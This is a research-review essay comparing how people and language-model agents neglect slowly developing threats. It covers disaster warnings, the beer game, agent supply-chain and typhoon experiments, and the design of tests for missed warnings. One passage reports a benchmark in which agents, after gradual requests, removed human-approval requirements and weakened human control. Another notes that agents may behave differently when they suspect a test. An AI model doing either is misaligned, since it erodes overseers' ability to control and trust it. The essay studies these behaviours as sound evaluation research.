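Many households that seem to neglect a hazard may understand it but lack the means to respond. Most of the studies Lindell and Perry reviewed found that people who perceived more risk were more likely to evacuate or prepare, but several found no relationship. Lindell and Perry acknowledge that people's motives for protecting themselves are still not entirely clear. People's beliefs about the available measures, such as how well they work, can matter more than their beliefs about how dangerous the hazard is.

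Practical obstacles can also stop people from acting on a decision. Some people want to evacuate but have no car, have no safe place to go or cannot move without help. Parents may refuse to leave until they have found their children. An observer who knew only that these people received the warning and stayed home might wrongly conclude that they had ignored it.

Money also affects whether people buy insurance. When the National Flood Insurance Program changed its pricing method and raised many premiums, the number of new policies fell by 11 to 39 per cent, depending on the size of the increase. The fall was greater in poorer areas.

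Some people also have less to lose than they appear to. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* finds that people buy more flood insurance when their home equity rises and less when it falls. An owner with little equity can default on the mortgage if a flood destroys the house, which leaves the lender with much of the loss. In the earlier formula, L is small for that owner even if the total damage is large, so going without insurance may be reasonable.

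Lack of money does not fully explain why people go without insurance. In *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance*, Collier, Huber and colleagues (2022) used more than two million yearly policy records to study owners whose heavily subsidised premiums went up. About a quarter cancelled, even though the new price was still too low to cover expected claims. Some owners may have been unable to afford it, but that would not explain why cancellations were most common when news coverage of the price rise was negative.

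Lindell and Perry also found that the cost, time and effort of a protective measure had only small and statistically insignificant effects on whether people adopted it. But most of the measures studied required little of any of these, so the result applies better to storing water than to raising a house above flood level. People's resources probably matter most for expensive measures, and their attention and habits for cheap ones.

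The same distinction applies to agents. An agent that has no army left and no gold to buy another cannot respond to an invasion, even if it clearly recognizes the danger.

### Warnings before the 2011 famine in Somalia

Slow hazards give people more time to look into the threat and prepare, but people do not always use it. In August 2010, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a United Nations food security unit began warning of a worsening food crisis in Somalia. The rains at the end of the year failed, and the warnings became more urgent. The United Nations declared a famine on 20 July 2011, about 11 months after the first warnings. *Mortality among Populations of Southern and Central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 more deaths than normal, about half of them among children under five.

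Donors increased their funding sharply only after the declaration. Hillbruner and Moloney (2012), who worked on the warnings, conclude in *When Early Warning Is Not Enough* that the system provided timely information but the response came too late. Forecasters had looked for and recognised the danger, so the main failure was in deciding and acting.

Donors had reasons to hesitate besides short-sightedness. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the worst-affected area and restricted aid agencies, and the World Food Programme had withdrawn from the south early in 2010. Charities also feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if their supplies reached the group. These obstacles reduced the share of the harm early aid could avert, but they also made an early start more important, because negotiating access takes time.

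### Ignoring orders already in the pipeline

Famines and floods are hard to study because no one can repeat them with different responses. The beer game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed to teach management, allows this kind of repetition on a small scale. Four players run a supply chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they decide how much beer to order from the next company in the chain, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week and owing a customer a case costs $1, so players lose money if they hold too much or too little.

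*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes an experiment in which customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week onwards. Nothing else changed, but the players' orders swung up and down. The swings grew from the retailer to the factory, a pattern researchers call the bullwhip effect. Factory orders reached an average peak of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Stocks ran out, then piled up well beyond their original level.

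Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives, but analysed only the 11 games, with 44 players, that had accurate enough written records. On average, teams spent ten times as much as they would have by following a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

Players mainly went wrong by ignoring much of the supply line, the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman described their orders with a formula, written here in simplified notation:

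order = max(0, D + a × (T − S − b × P)).

D is the demand the player expects, T is the target, S is the current stock minus unfilled orders, and P is the supply line. The number a is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and b is the share of the supply line that they take into account. The best value of b is 1, but the average among players was 0.34.

Suppose a player needs 12 more cases and has already ordered them. A player who counts the whole supply line orders nothing more, but one who counts only 34 per cent of it acts as if about 4 cases were coming and orders 8 more. The next week, with 20 cases on the way, that player still feels about 5 short and orders those too. All 25 eventually arrive, leaving the player with 13 too many. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

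The surplus is foreseeable because each player keeps a written record of their orders. Yet most players blamed outside events for swings that their own decisions had caused. Unlike people who fail to notice a threat, the players saw the shortage and responded, but they did not allow for the orders they had already placed. An agent facing a slow threat could likewise build far more defences than it needs if it counts only the finished ones when judging its safety.

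### Language models in the beer game

Language models can make the same mistake. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, had DeepSeek and GPT models play 20 rounds of a version of the game in which customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases, and the players knew this in advance. They ran each setup 32 times. Orders became more variable towards the factory, and all the models gave less weight to outstanding orders than to the stock they had. Models trained to reason at length ordered more steadily but still had both problems.

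Jiang and colleagues also compared the models' orders with those of people who had played a similar game at two American universities. The table shows the variance of the orders, which measures how widely they swung.

| Players | Mean variance | Median variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.4 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 13.9 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 8,434 | 20.5 |
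| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 1,148 | 30.9 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models were much more stable than people. The means support this, but the medians for the two groups are far closer, so a few people who placed enormous orders account for most of the difference. Orders from both the typical model and the typical person varied much more than customer demand, which had a variance of only about 6.7.

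*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions in 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Older models spent roughly twice as much as the students. Among newer models, GPT-5 mini spent 33 per cent less and Qwen-3 4B spent 77 per cent less. With a spending limit and extra information about demand, the best group of agents spent 80 per cent less.

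Results varied widely between runs. Over 30 runs of the same 25-week game, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst run. The reported savings imply that the average student team spent roughly 6,000 to 7,000, so the agents usually did better than an average team but could do worse.

Long and colleagues attribute these bad runs at least partly to systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting beer already on the way. Random variation in the models' answers does not fully explain the runs. When the researchers asked Qwen-3 4B for each order 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, its orders remained just as unstable. Reinforcement learning on simulated supply chains made the agents more reliable.

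### A typhoon warning for agents

The ordinary beer game has no warning, so it cannot show whether agents heed one. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) added a typhoon that might close the port between the factory and an importer. On day 11, all four companies learned of a 50 per cent chance that the port would close. On day 15, an update raised this to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30 per cent. Any closure began on day 17 and lasted three days.

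An order took four days to arrive, so the importer could build up stock in time only by ordering on day 11 or 12. The warning window was six days and the response time four, which left two days to place the order. The update came too late for building up stock, but the agents could still respond to it by stopping further orders.

For comparison, Joo and colleagues used an ordering rule that counted the whole supply line and had only the importer build a reserve, equal to its expected shortage. The table shows the extra orders each chain placed when the update raised the probability, and how much the warning changed the chain's expected cost across all outcomes.

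| Chain | Extra orders | Share of supply line counted | Change in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering rule | 14.0 | 100% | −2.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 69% to 90% | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 47% to 80% | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 52% to 84% | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 27% or less | +169.4 |

Three of the four models overreacted, and none ignored the warning. The cost increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet did worse with the warning on all ten sequences of customer demand. Their retailers and wholesalers also built up stock, although the port did not supply them directly. In the Sonnet chain, this drained the importer's stock when the importer most needed it.

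Sonnet also reacted late. It placed only 27 per cent of its extra orders on the two days when they could arrive before the port closed, compared with 51 per cent for Terra. While the port was closed, its importer ordered about two more units a day, which could not arrive until the port reopened. This resembles the habit of Sterman's players but is more extreme, because at two of the four companies Sonnet's agents ordered more when they already had more on the way.

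Even an ideally sized reserve would have saved little. Over 1,000 simulated sequences of demand, the best rule was to reserve only half the expected shortage, which saved 6.3, about 11 per cent of the typhoon's expected cost. Larger reserves soon cost more than they saved, and a reserve of twice the expected shortage lost money even when the port closed. An agent that ignored the warning would have done better than Opus or Sonnet.

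These results are evidence against the idea that agents generally neglect warnings, but they apply only to warnings that agents don't have to look for. Once the authorities had issued the warning, it appeared in every prompt, and the agents had to choose an order every day. Joo and colleagues suggest that repeated ordering may encourage overreaction, because each day under a warning is another chance to add a little more. They cite earlier work in which models that gave a single answer after reading hurricane forecasts often set the alert level too low. They also ran all four models at low reasoning effort with only one wording of the prompt.

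The experiment did not give people the same typhoon warnings, so it does not show whether agents overreact more than people do. Joo and colleagues tested a rule based on the average habits of Sterman's players, but they had to choose how the rule would respond to a warning. The direct comparison with people therefore covers only how much of the supply line players and agents counted when ordering, and how quickly they closed a gap in their stock. Sterman's players closed about 26 per cent of a gap each round, while Sonnet's agents closed only 6 to 8 per cent and the other models' agents closed 13 to 28 per cent.

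### How far the comparison holds

People and agents are easiest to compare when both have the relevant information and must decide how much to do about it. In the beer game, both can respond to a visible shortage by ordering more and forget the orders already on their way. They face the same delays and costs, and researchers can measure their mistakes with the same formula.

The comparison between people and agents is much weaker for noticing threats. People hear sirens, smell smoke and see their neighbours leaving without deciding to check anything. Lindell and Perry describe receiving and attending to information as largely automatic. An agent learns only what its harness shows it or what it asks for, a difference that Andrews and colleagues call the sensorium effect. Even passive monitoring, such as happening to hear the news, gives people information that an agent may never receive.

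People and language model agents also have different reasons for delay. An agent doesn't fear losing its home, tire after a night of false alarms or have to balance a household budget. It may run short of gold in a game or room in its context window, but these limits work differently from human ones. Human impatience is also a poor guide to how models behave, because the evidence on models is mixed. In choices about money, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found small models more patient than people, but Goli and Singh (2024) found GPT-4 less patient.

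Agents may nevertheless have learned some human habits from text. Their training data includes descriptions of the beer game and the mistakes people typically make in it. A model could reproduce the bullwhip effect because it has read about it, or because anyone who does not add up the orders can easily make the mistake of ordering whatever seems to be missing. Joo and colleagues left the game's name out of their prompts to make the first explanation less likely, but a model might still recognise the setup.

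A model can also reproduce an average human tendency without otherwise behaving much like people. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave language models the tasks from nine published human experiments on business decisions. The models usually reproduced the main effect but often failed to match the spread of human answers. They were older models, such as GPT-4, and none used extended reasoning.

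Attempts to correct ordering mistakes provide the strongest sign that people and language models may make similar mistakes for different reasons. According to Long and colleagues, showing human players their stock and outstanding orders typically helps, but showing language models the same information did little good and often made their orders swing more. However, Jiang and colleagues reduced the swings by sharing stock levels and unfilled orders across the whole chain, so the outcome may depend on the model and the information it is given.

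## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

All four explanations can account for a lost game, so researchers cannot tell which is right by counting losses. The explanations predict different results only when researchers change the task to remove one fault and leave the others in place.

A simple model illustrates this. Suppose a competent agent completes each of the four steps of a good response (looking, recognising, deciding and acting) 90 per cent of the time, so it deals with about 66 per cent of threats. Now suppose four other agents have one fault each:

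- An agent that does not check looks only 30 per cent of the time.
- An agent that sees threats and does not act completes the last step only 30 per cent of the time.
- An agent that favours near-term gains decides to respond only 30 per cent of the time if the response is costly.
- An agent that is weak at all long tasks completes every step 70 per cent of the time.

The table shows the share of cases each agent would deal with. In the standard case, a danger grows slowly, the agent has to call a tool to see it, and responding takes a lot of resources. Each other row changes one feature of the standard case.

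| Condition | Does not check | Sees and does not act | Favours near-term gains | Weak at all long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 22% | 22% | 22% | 24% |
| Shown automatically | 73% | 24% | 24% | 34% |
| Cheap response | 22% | 22% | 66% | 24% |
| Sudden change | 22% | 22% | 22% | 31% |
| Opportunity, not danger | 22% | 22% to 66% | 22% | 24% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. In the standard case, the four agents are almost impossible to tell apart. Showing the information automatically mainly helps the agent that does not check, and a response that needs few resources helps only the agent that favours near-term gains. A sudden change helps the generally weak agent because it no longer has to compare readings taken many turns apart. The last row covers the earlier comparison between warnings and opportunities. There, the agent that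 sees and does not act reaches 66 per cent if it disregards only warnings, and otherwise stays at 22.

An agent may also have two faults at once. An agent that neither checks for threats nor accepts short-term sacrifices would deal with about 7 per cent of them. Showing it the information automatically would raise that to 24 per cent, and making the response require little sacrifice would raise it to 22 per cent, so neither change alone would appear to solve the problem. Both together would raise it to 73 per cent. Researchers therefore need to test combinations of changes as well as single ones.

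### The experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the features that researchers vary, so four features with two versions each give 16 conditions. It is difficult to change one feature without accidentally changing the others.

One test would vary how quickly the threat develops. In every game, a rival's progress reaches an alarming level at turn 150, the rival wins at turn 180 unless the agent stops it, and a countermeasure takes 10 turns to work. The rival's progress climbs steadily from turn 90 in the slow version, but stays flat until turn 149 and then jumps in the sudden version. From turn 150 the two games are identical. The slow version gives the agent more evidence, so a careful agent should do at least as well in it. If agents do worse, the gradual build-up itself is making them less cautious.

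Testing only two speeds may not be enough. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually distorted the sensor readings of simulated robots at 16 different rates and recorded when monitoring software raised an alarm. Detection went from almost never to almost always over a narrow range of rates, so two speeds on the same side of such a threshold could show no difference. In one unstable robot, moderate distortion caused a fall within about 30 steps, but the software needed about 50 steps of data to detect the distortion. These robots did not use language models, so the result can help in designing the test but is not evidence about language model agents.

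To test visibility, the automatic version should add to each turn's report exactly the text the tool would return on request. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment. Agents chose among four actions under a hidden rule that changed without notice, and could try out cases of their own to learn the rule. Average accuracy rose by 9.4 points when earlier cases and choices stayed in view, and by 6.2 points when the rule never changed. This supports the idea that agents often fail to gather evidence they could use. But keeping earlier cases in view gave the agents more evidence as well as easier access to it. The rule also changed abruptly, and the task involved no threat.

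The test should vary what the agent gives up to respond, while keeping the amount of work the same. A defence might cost 100 gold in one version and 500 in the other, with the same tool calls and the same 10-turn delay. Both prices must be low enough that defending is still the right choice. For the last feature, the opportunity should raise the agent's chance of winning by as much as the danger would lower it.

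The experiment also needs games in which no threat arrives. Without them, an agent that built walls in every game would look vigilant. Hong's detectors show why this matters, since for one robot they raised false alarms in 12 to 44 per cent of runs that had almost no distortion.

Starting each condition from the same saved game would remove much of the luck from the comparison. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) used a similar method to study what agents do when a reliable group of tools silently stops working. Each run split into branches with the same past, including one in which the tools did not change. In Civilization VI, researchers could save a game at turn 90, restore the agent's context along with the position, and continue the game once in each condition.

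Researchers could also start some branches with a short summary instead of the full history. Agents should do better in those branches if a long history causes the neglect, but not if they have a fixed habit of not checking.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the missed-warning rate. Andrews and colleagues calculated it as the share of detectable defeats in which the agent made no check in the last 20 turns. This rate can mislead when researchers compare conditions, because it depends on how many games agents lose. Suppose agents lose 80 of 100 games and miss the warning in 32 of those, or 40 per cent. If a better countermeasure then lets 24 of the agents that did check win, missed warnings make up 32 of 56 defeats, or 57 per cent, even though agents check as often as before. Researchers can avoid this by planting a threat in every game and dividing missed warnings by the number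 of threats.

Two delays show where a response broke down. The first runs from the turn when the threat becomes detectable to the turn when the agent first mentions it in its reasoning or diary. The second runs from that mention to the first effective action, meaning one that would prevent some of the loss if the agent continued it. The agent fails if the two delays total more than w − r, which is 20 turns here. An agent that mentions the threat after 22 turns and acts 2 turns later fails because it was slow to look or to recognise the threat. An agent that mentions it after 3 turns and acts 21 turns later also fails, but because it was slow to decide or act.

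The log of tool calls can divide the first delay into the time before the agent checks and the time between checking and mentioning the threat. This distinction matters because agents can read evidence without understanding it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the environment of command-line tasks that agents could otherwise complete. The agents often came across evidence of the change but did not work out its cause.

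Studies of other systems show why it is worth measuring detection and response separately. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an analysis of silent failures in a working agent system, detecting a failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), which tested software for managing gradual changes in a classifier's data, detection time rose from 15 for a sudden change to 19 for a slow one, and recovery time rose from 58 to 72. Both increased by about a quarter, but most of the extra time came after detection.

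Some agents will never mention the threat, and leaving them out of the average would make the group look quicker than it is. Suppose that in ten games with a 20-turn limit, five agents mention the threat after 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 turns, and the other five never do. The average for the five that mention it is 5.8 turns. Counting the other five as 20 turns each raises the average to 12.9, which better describes the group.

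Statisticians call runs that end before the agent responds censored, and they have standard methods for analyzing them. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied these methods to 84,540 runs in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for one twice as large. It estimated the chance of taking the small reward at each step among agents that had waited until then. The same method would show whether an agent that has ignored a threat for 15 turns is still likely to respond.

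Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a mention of the threat. Bogdanov and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' stated reasons for giving in, then checked 200 of its labels by hand and found close agreement (a kappa of 0.83). Labels for mentions of a threat would need a similar check. If an agent acts on the threat without mentioning it, the action should count as a mention.

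The final measure is the agent's total loss compared with that of a policy that follows the timing rule, checking at least every w − r turns and preparing only when preparation is worthwhile. In the earlier example (a 30 per cent chance of losing 100, half of which preparation averts at a cost of 10), the average losses, leaving out the small cost of checking, are:

| Policy | Loss if threatened | Loss if not | Average loss | Excess over timing rule |
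|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the timing rule | 60 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Always prepare | 60 | 10 | 25 | 7 |
| Never prepare | 100 | 0 | 30 | 12 |

This measure penalises overreaction as well as neglect. An agent could have a missed-warning rate of zero and still lose more than necessary because it prepared for threats that never came.

### Scripted and human players

The timing rule also needs to be tested in the game, using two scripts that Andrews and colleagues did not run. One script would follow the rule with the same tools as the agent, which would show whether the threat was avoidable. The other would play the same way but never check, which would show how much checking helps. If both lose equally often, the agent's failure to check did no harm.

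People should play through the same text interface as the agents, with the same instructions. If they could see the game screen, a difference in results could come from either the player or the interface. If people using only text also forget to ask about rivals, the interface is probably the cause. A whole game takes thousands of tool calls, so it would be more practical for volunteers to play 90 turns from a saved position. Even a few players can show that a disaster is avoidable, as the two finance professionals did in the simulation of Han and colleagues, but estimating how often people miss a warning would take many more.

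### Dating the moment a threat becomes serious

Unlike planted threats, most threats in ordinary games have no known start. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide a way to date them in a separate Civilization V benchmark, also called *CivBench*. Its language models set the overall strategy, and the game's built-in AI moves the units. For every turn, the researchers estimated each player's chance of winning the game.

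They started with 551 finished games, usually with eight players. For each player and turn, they recorded 23 quantities, including technologies, cities, votes and military strength, along with how far the game had progressed. A small neural network turned these into a score u for each player, and then into a probability:

chance that player i wins = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ)).

The probabilities add up to 1, so one player's chance rises only if another's falls. The network was trained to give high probabilities to players who went on to win. In games it had not seen, it ranked an eventual winner above an eventual loser 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a method based only on the in-game score. The score was especially poor at predicting non-conquest victories, which an agent can easily overlook because they need not involve an attack on it.

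A rival could count as a serious threat from the first turn on which its chance of winning passes a set level and stays above it for, say, five turns. The break-even probability, C/(L × e), is a natural choice for that level. It was 0.2 in the earlier example, but a real game would need its own figure, since players in an eight-player game start with an average chance of 0.125. The estimate for turn 150 uses only the state of the game up to that point, to avoid judging the agent with hindsight. If the agent's tools would have revealed the danger only later, its delay should be measured from that later turn.

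The estimates have some weaknesses. In 146 of the 551 games, the eventual winner had not been the strongest player over the whole game, so some threats would appear late in the estimates. The network also uses data from only one turn at a time, so it can miss the momentum of a war. For Civilization VI, it would need retraining on far more than the 23 games that Andrews and colleagues collected. Many of these could be generated cheaply by having built-in opponents play each other, but in Civilization V the predictions became somewhat less accurate when Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained the network on one type of player and tested it on another.

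Another problem is that the network learns from games in which players fought back, so it will give a low probability to a threat they usually stop, even if ignoring that threat would be disastrous. The formula for preparing requires the chance of a loss if the agent does nothing about the threat. Researchers could estimate this by replaying saved positions with a script that carries on as before and counting how often the rival wins.

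In the Civilization V games, every turn's report includes victory progress, so agents do not have to look for it. Most language models still changed their intended route to victory only two to six times a game, while the built-in AI changed about 20 times. The models usually changed after their own chances had fallen well below average. Failure to check cannot explain these late changes, but they may not be mistakes, because a player that is doing well has little reason to switch.

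### How many games it would take

The missed-warning rate of 8 in 20 (40 per cent) has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 64 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula for error bars is unreliable for small evaluations and often makes the bars far too narrow. The formula works fairly well for 8 in 20, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed 1 warning in 5 defeats, it gives an impossible range of −15 to 55 per cent, while an exact method gives about 1 to 72 per cent.

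Suppose researchers want to know whether showing victory progress automatically would halve the rate, from 40 to 20 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if it is not. The number of games in each arm is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8))² / (0.4 − 0.2)²,

which rounds up to 82. The 0.3 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. Andrews and colleagues put the cost of a full game at $31 to $229 in model fees, so the two arms would cost about $5,000 to $38,000. At two to eight hours a game, they would also occupy one computer for between two weeks and two months.

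The factorial design splits the 164 games over 16 conditions, which leaves only about ten in each, but a comparison of automatic and on-request information still has 82 games on each side. The same 164 games also allow comparisons of slow with sudden, cheap with costly, and danger with opportunity.

Testing how changes work in combination takes more games than testing a single change. To learn whether automatic information helps more when the response takes few resources, researchers have to compare two differences, and detecting a 20-point gap between them takes about four times as many games. The test would need 656 games, or 41 per condition, and would cost $20,000 to $150,000.

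Starting from saved games would reduce the cost. Playing from turn 90 to turn 180 covers about 30 per cent of a 300-turn game. If fees rise in proportion to turns, 656 branches would cost roughly $6,000 to $45,000, plus the cost of playing the openings of 41 games. Comparing branches of the same game also removes differences between games, making the comparisons more precise. But because branches of one game are not independent, 16 of them provide less evidence than 16 separate games about how often agents miss warnings in general.

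Using the Civilization V benchmark would also save money. Because the built-in AI handles the units, each language model player cost between about $0.65 and $52 a game. Win probabilities may also help, since they carry more information than a single win or loss. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that their ratings of some agents settled after 20 to 30 games, while others took 50 to 60. The only change their interface would need is to hide victory progress until the agent asks for it.

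### Whether gradual change lowers caution

Comparing slow and sudden threats tests the old story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) look for a similar effect in office agents. A simulated user asks for harmless file edits and later makes a dangerous request, such as removing the human approval requirement from a software release policy. Across nine models, agents made the dangerous change in 44.4 per cent of cases.

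Agents complied less often when the dangerous request came first than when it came between the third and tenth turns. Scenarios that built up slowly also succeeded most consistently across models. GPT-5.3 Codex made the dangerous change in 72 per cent of those, compared with 23.1 per cent of all cases.

The benchmark does not isolate the effect of gradualness. Its slow and abrupt scenarios involve different files and requests, so their subject matter could explain the difference in how agents handle them. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex made every dangerous change in one group of scenarios about weakening human control, regardless of its results in other scenarios. The benchmark includes 22 harmless scenarios, but these test whether agents refuse everything. Bisconti and colleagues also ran each scenario only once per model.

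A proper control would end every version of a scenario with the same request about the same file. One version would make the request immediately, another would put several unrelated harmless tasks before it, and a third would lead up to it by small steps. If agents comply equally often after unrelated tasks and after small steps, the length of the conversation matters rather than the gradual approach. If they comply more often after small steps, gradual change lowers their caution. Even then, the result would concern only requests from a user, and an agent might respond differently to a danger that grows without anyone asking it to do anything.

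### What could make the results misleading

Agents have been trained on a decade of guides and forum discussions about Civilization VI, so they may know roughly when computer opponents tend to win and check on them only then. Changing the rules, such as the number of points needed for a diplomatic victory, would make memorised timings less useful. An invented game would make them even less useful, but its instructions would have to explain the rules well enough that an agent did not miss a threat because it misunderstood the game.

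Tool failures can be mistaken for neglect. If a request for victory progress returns an error, the log records a check even though the agent has learned nothing from it. Researchers should count only successful calls as checks and report failures separately for each condition. They should also confirm that the agent can still avert every planted threat, just as Singh and colleagues checked that their altered tasks remained solvable.

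The main experiment should describe each tool without recommending when to use it. The CivBench playbook tells agents to call the victory-progress tool every 20 turns and to check all six types of victory. An agent that doesn't do so has failed to follow advice, which is different from never having thought of checking. The effect of such advice can also vary greatly between models. When Ye told agents to keep using the last tool that had worked and to switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's score for adapting to changes rose from 0.14 to 0.86, while the score of mimo-v2.5, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, rose only from 0.13 to 0.15. The automatic reports should also be neutral. CivBench marks some dangers with exclamation marks and phrases such as "MUCH STRONGER", and reports written that way would test the effect of alarming language as well as of visibility.

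Finally, a model may realise that it is in a test and therefore check more carefully. Ye audited the agents' runs for signs of this. Researchers could separately analyse runs that mention a test, although a model may suspect one without writing it down. If suspicion were equally common in every condition, it would change the overall rate of neglect more than the differences between conditions. But a rival whose progress jumps at turn 150 may look more artificial than one that has been climbing for 60 turns. Agents might then respond better to the sudden threat because it looks like a test, and researchers could mistake this for a boiling-frog effect. Giving the jump an ordinary cause within the game, such as one rival capturing another's capital, would reduce that risk.

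## Whether reminders, alarms and forecasting tools correct the neglect

If agents fail to stop slow threats because they never check for them, a better harness should solve the problem without any change to the model. The harness could remind the agent to check, run the check itself, raise an alarm or supply a forecast. Most of these remedies should do little if agents already check but don't act on what they find.

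In CivBench, checking more often would most clearly have helped in the 8 defeats where the agent never checked near the end, though earlier checks might also have helped in some of the other 12.

### Reminders and forced checks

The CivBench playbook includes the reminder "You only know what you explicitly query" and a recommendation to check victory progress every 20 turns. Agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In the earlier example, where the warning window is 20 turns and a response takes 10, that would give them a 13 to 33 per cent chance of checking in time. Checking every 20 turns would give only a 50 per cent chance, so even the recommended checks were too infrequent for a threat that fast.

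Earlier versions of the playbook had hard triggers, such as an order to spend gold before ending the turn whenever the total passed 500. Andrews and colleagues softened these "to allow more organic behaviour" and did not compare the two versions, so it is unknown whether agents would obey a firm order to check. The harness could go further and call the tool itself every ten turns, adding the result to the agent's context. Andrews and colleagues propose scheduled queries but describe them as a hypothesis.

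The advice may have failed partly because it was one item among more than 200 lines of standing instructions. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) gave three models a formatting rule along with other work, such as arithmetic problems. The models most often broke rules that applied at the end of an answer, such as closing with a set phrase. Compliance hardly fell for rules that applied throughout, such as avoiding certain words. A check due in 20 turns is more like the closing phrase, because the agent has to remember it after doing a lot of other work.

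Mittal then put the rule under a prominent heading and added a reminder at the end of the prompt. Compliance rose from 67–88 per cent to 90–100 per cent. This increase probably overstates the effect of the reminder, because the new prompts also left out a writing task that the original ones had included. The models were 3 to 11 percentage points less accurate on single arithmetic problems when they had a formatting rule to follow. All these tests used single prompts, not long runs.

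Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, tested reminders in long coding tasks. Software checked each tool result and, when needed, inserted a reminder just before the agent's next action. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, followed 45.8 per cent of the reminders, and its average success rate on three benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 39.2 per cent. After extra training in coding and following instructions, it followed 77.1 per cent of reminders.

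The agent received these reminders when it needed them but ignored more than half, so its neglect cannot be explained by a failure to look. The result supports the view that agents see threats but do not act on them, although a model this small may not have understood every reminder.

### Diaries and stored intentions

The CivBench diary is meant to keep plans from being lost when the context window fills, but Andrews and colleagues leave open whether it helps or hinders agents in carrying out those plans. All 23 games in the main dataset ran to completion, while only 4 of 19 development runs without the full harness reached a natural end. This difference is not evidence about the diary, because they admitted a game to the dataset only if it reached a conclusion or the turn limit, and the development runs used very basic software that may have failed for other reasons. They acknowledge that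 this was not a controlled comparison.

A diary also helps only if the agent rereads it at the right time. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) proposes using ordinary code to store each intention as a record outside the model, update it when the plan changes and work out when it is due. An agent that decided at turn 100 to check on a rival at turn 110 would then get a prompt at turn 110.

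The system in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* also stores intentions, but it separates recognising that an intention is due from deciding whether to act on it. It did better than existing memory methods on delayed tasks while limiting unnecessary interventions. Both designs address forgetting, so they could help an agent that had planned to check on a rival but not one that had never thought of doing so.

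### Misses and false alarms

An alarm does not require the agent to plan ahead. The harness could measure each rival's progress every turn and alert the agent when that progress passed a set level. A lower level would catch more threats but also cause more false alarms.

Suppose 10 of 100 runs contain a real threat. An alarm with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent catches 8 of the 10 threats and goes off in 9 of the 90 safe runs. More than half of its alarms are false because safe runs are much more common. The table compares it with a stricter and a more sensitive alarm. As in the earlier example, responding costs 10 and averts a loss of 50, so the agent gains 40 from each threat caught and loses 10 on each false alarm.

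| Alarm | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Net gain if the agent always responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 1 | 190 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 9 | 230 |
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 36 | 0 |

The sensitive alarm catches the most threats, but its false alarms cancel the entire gain. It would be the best of the three if the agent responded to each alarm with a quick check, at a cost of 0.1, and built defences only when the threat was real. The net gain would then be about 355, compared with 318 for the moderate alarm. The agent would have to read the check correctly and avoid overreacting, but most of the models in Joo and colleagues' typhoon experiment overreacted.

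Language models would make poor alarms at the error rates reported in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The paper tested six leading models by having them read 600 finished software-engineering runs, 306 of which had failed. GPT-5.5 caught 82 per cent of the failures, but the figures imply that it also flagged 55 per cent of the successful runs as failures. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 17 per cent of the successful runs but caught only 32 per cent of the failures.

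In the example, GPT-5.5 would catch about 8 threats and raise 49 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 would catch 3 and raise 15. An agent that responded to every alarm would do worse with either model than with no alarm. A live alarm would also have less information than these models had, since they could read the whole run.

Simple rules can also miss unsafe actions. The same researchers found 65 such actions in their collection of runs, including deleting data to free up space, and a keyword search missed 77 per cent of them.

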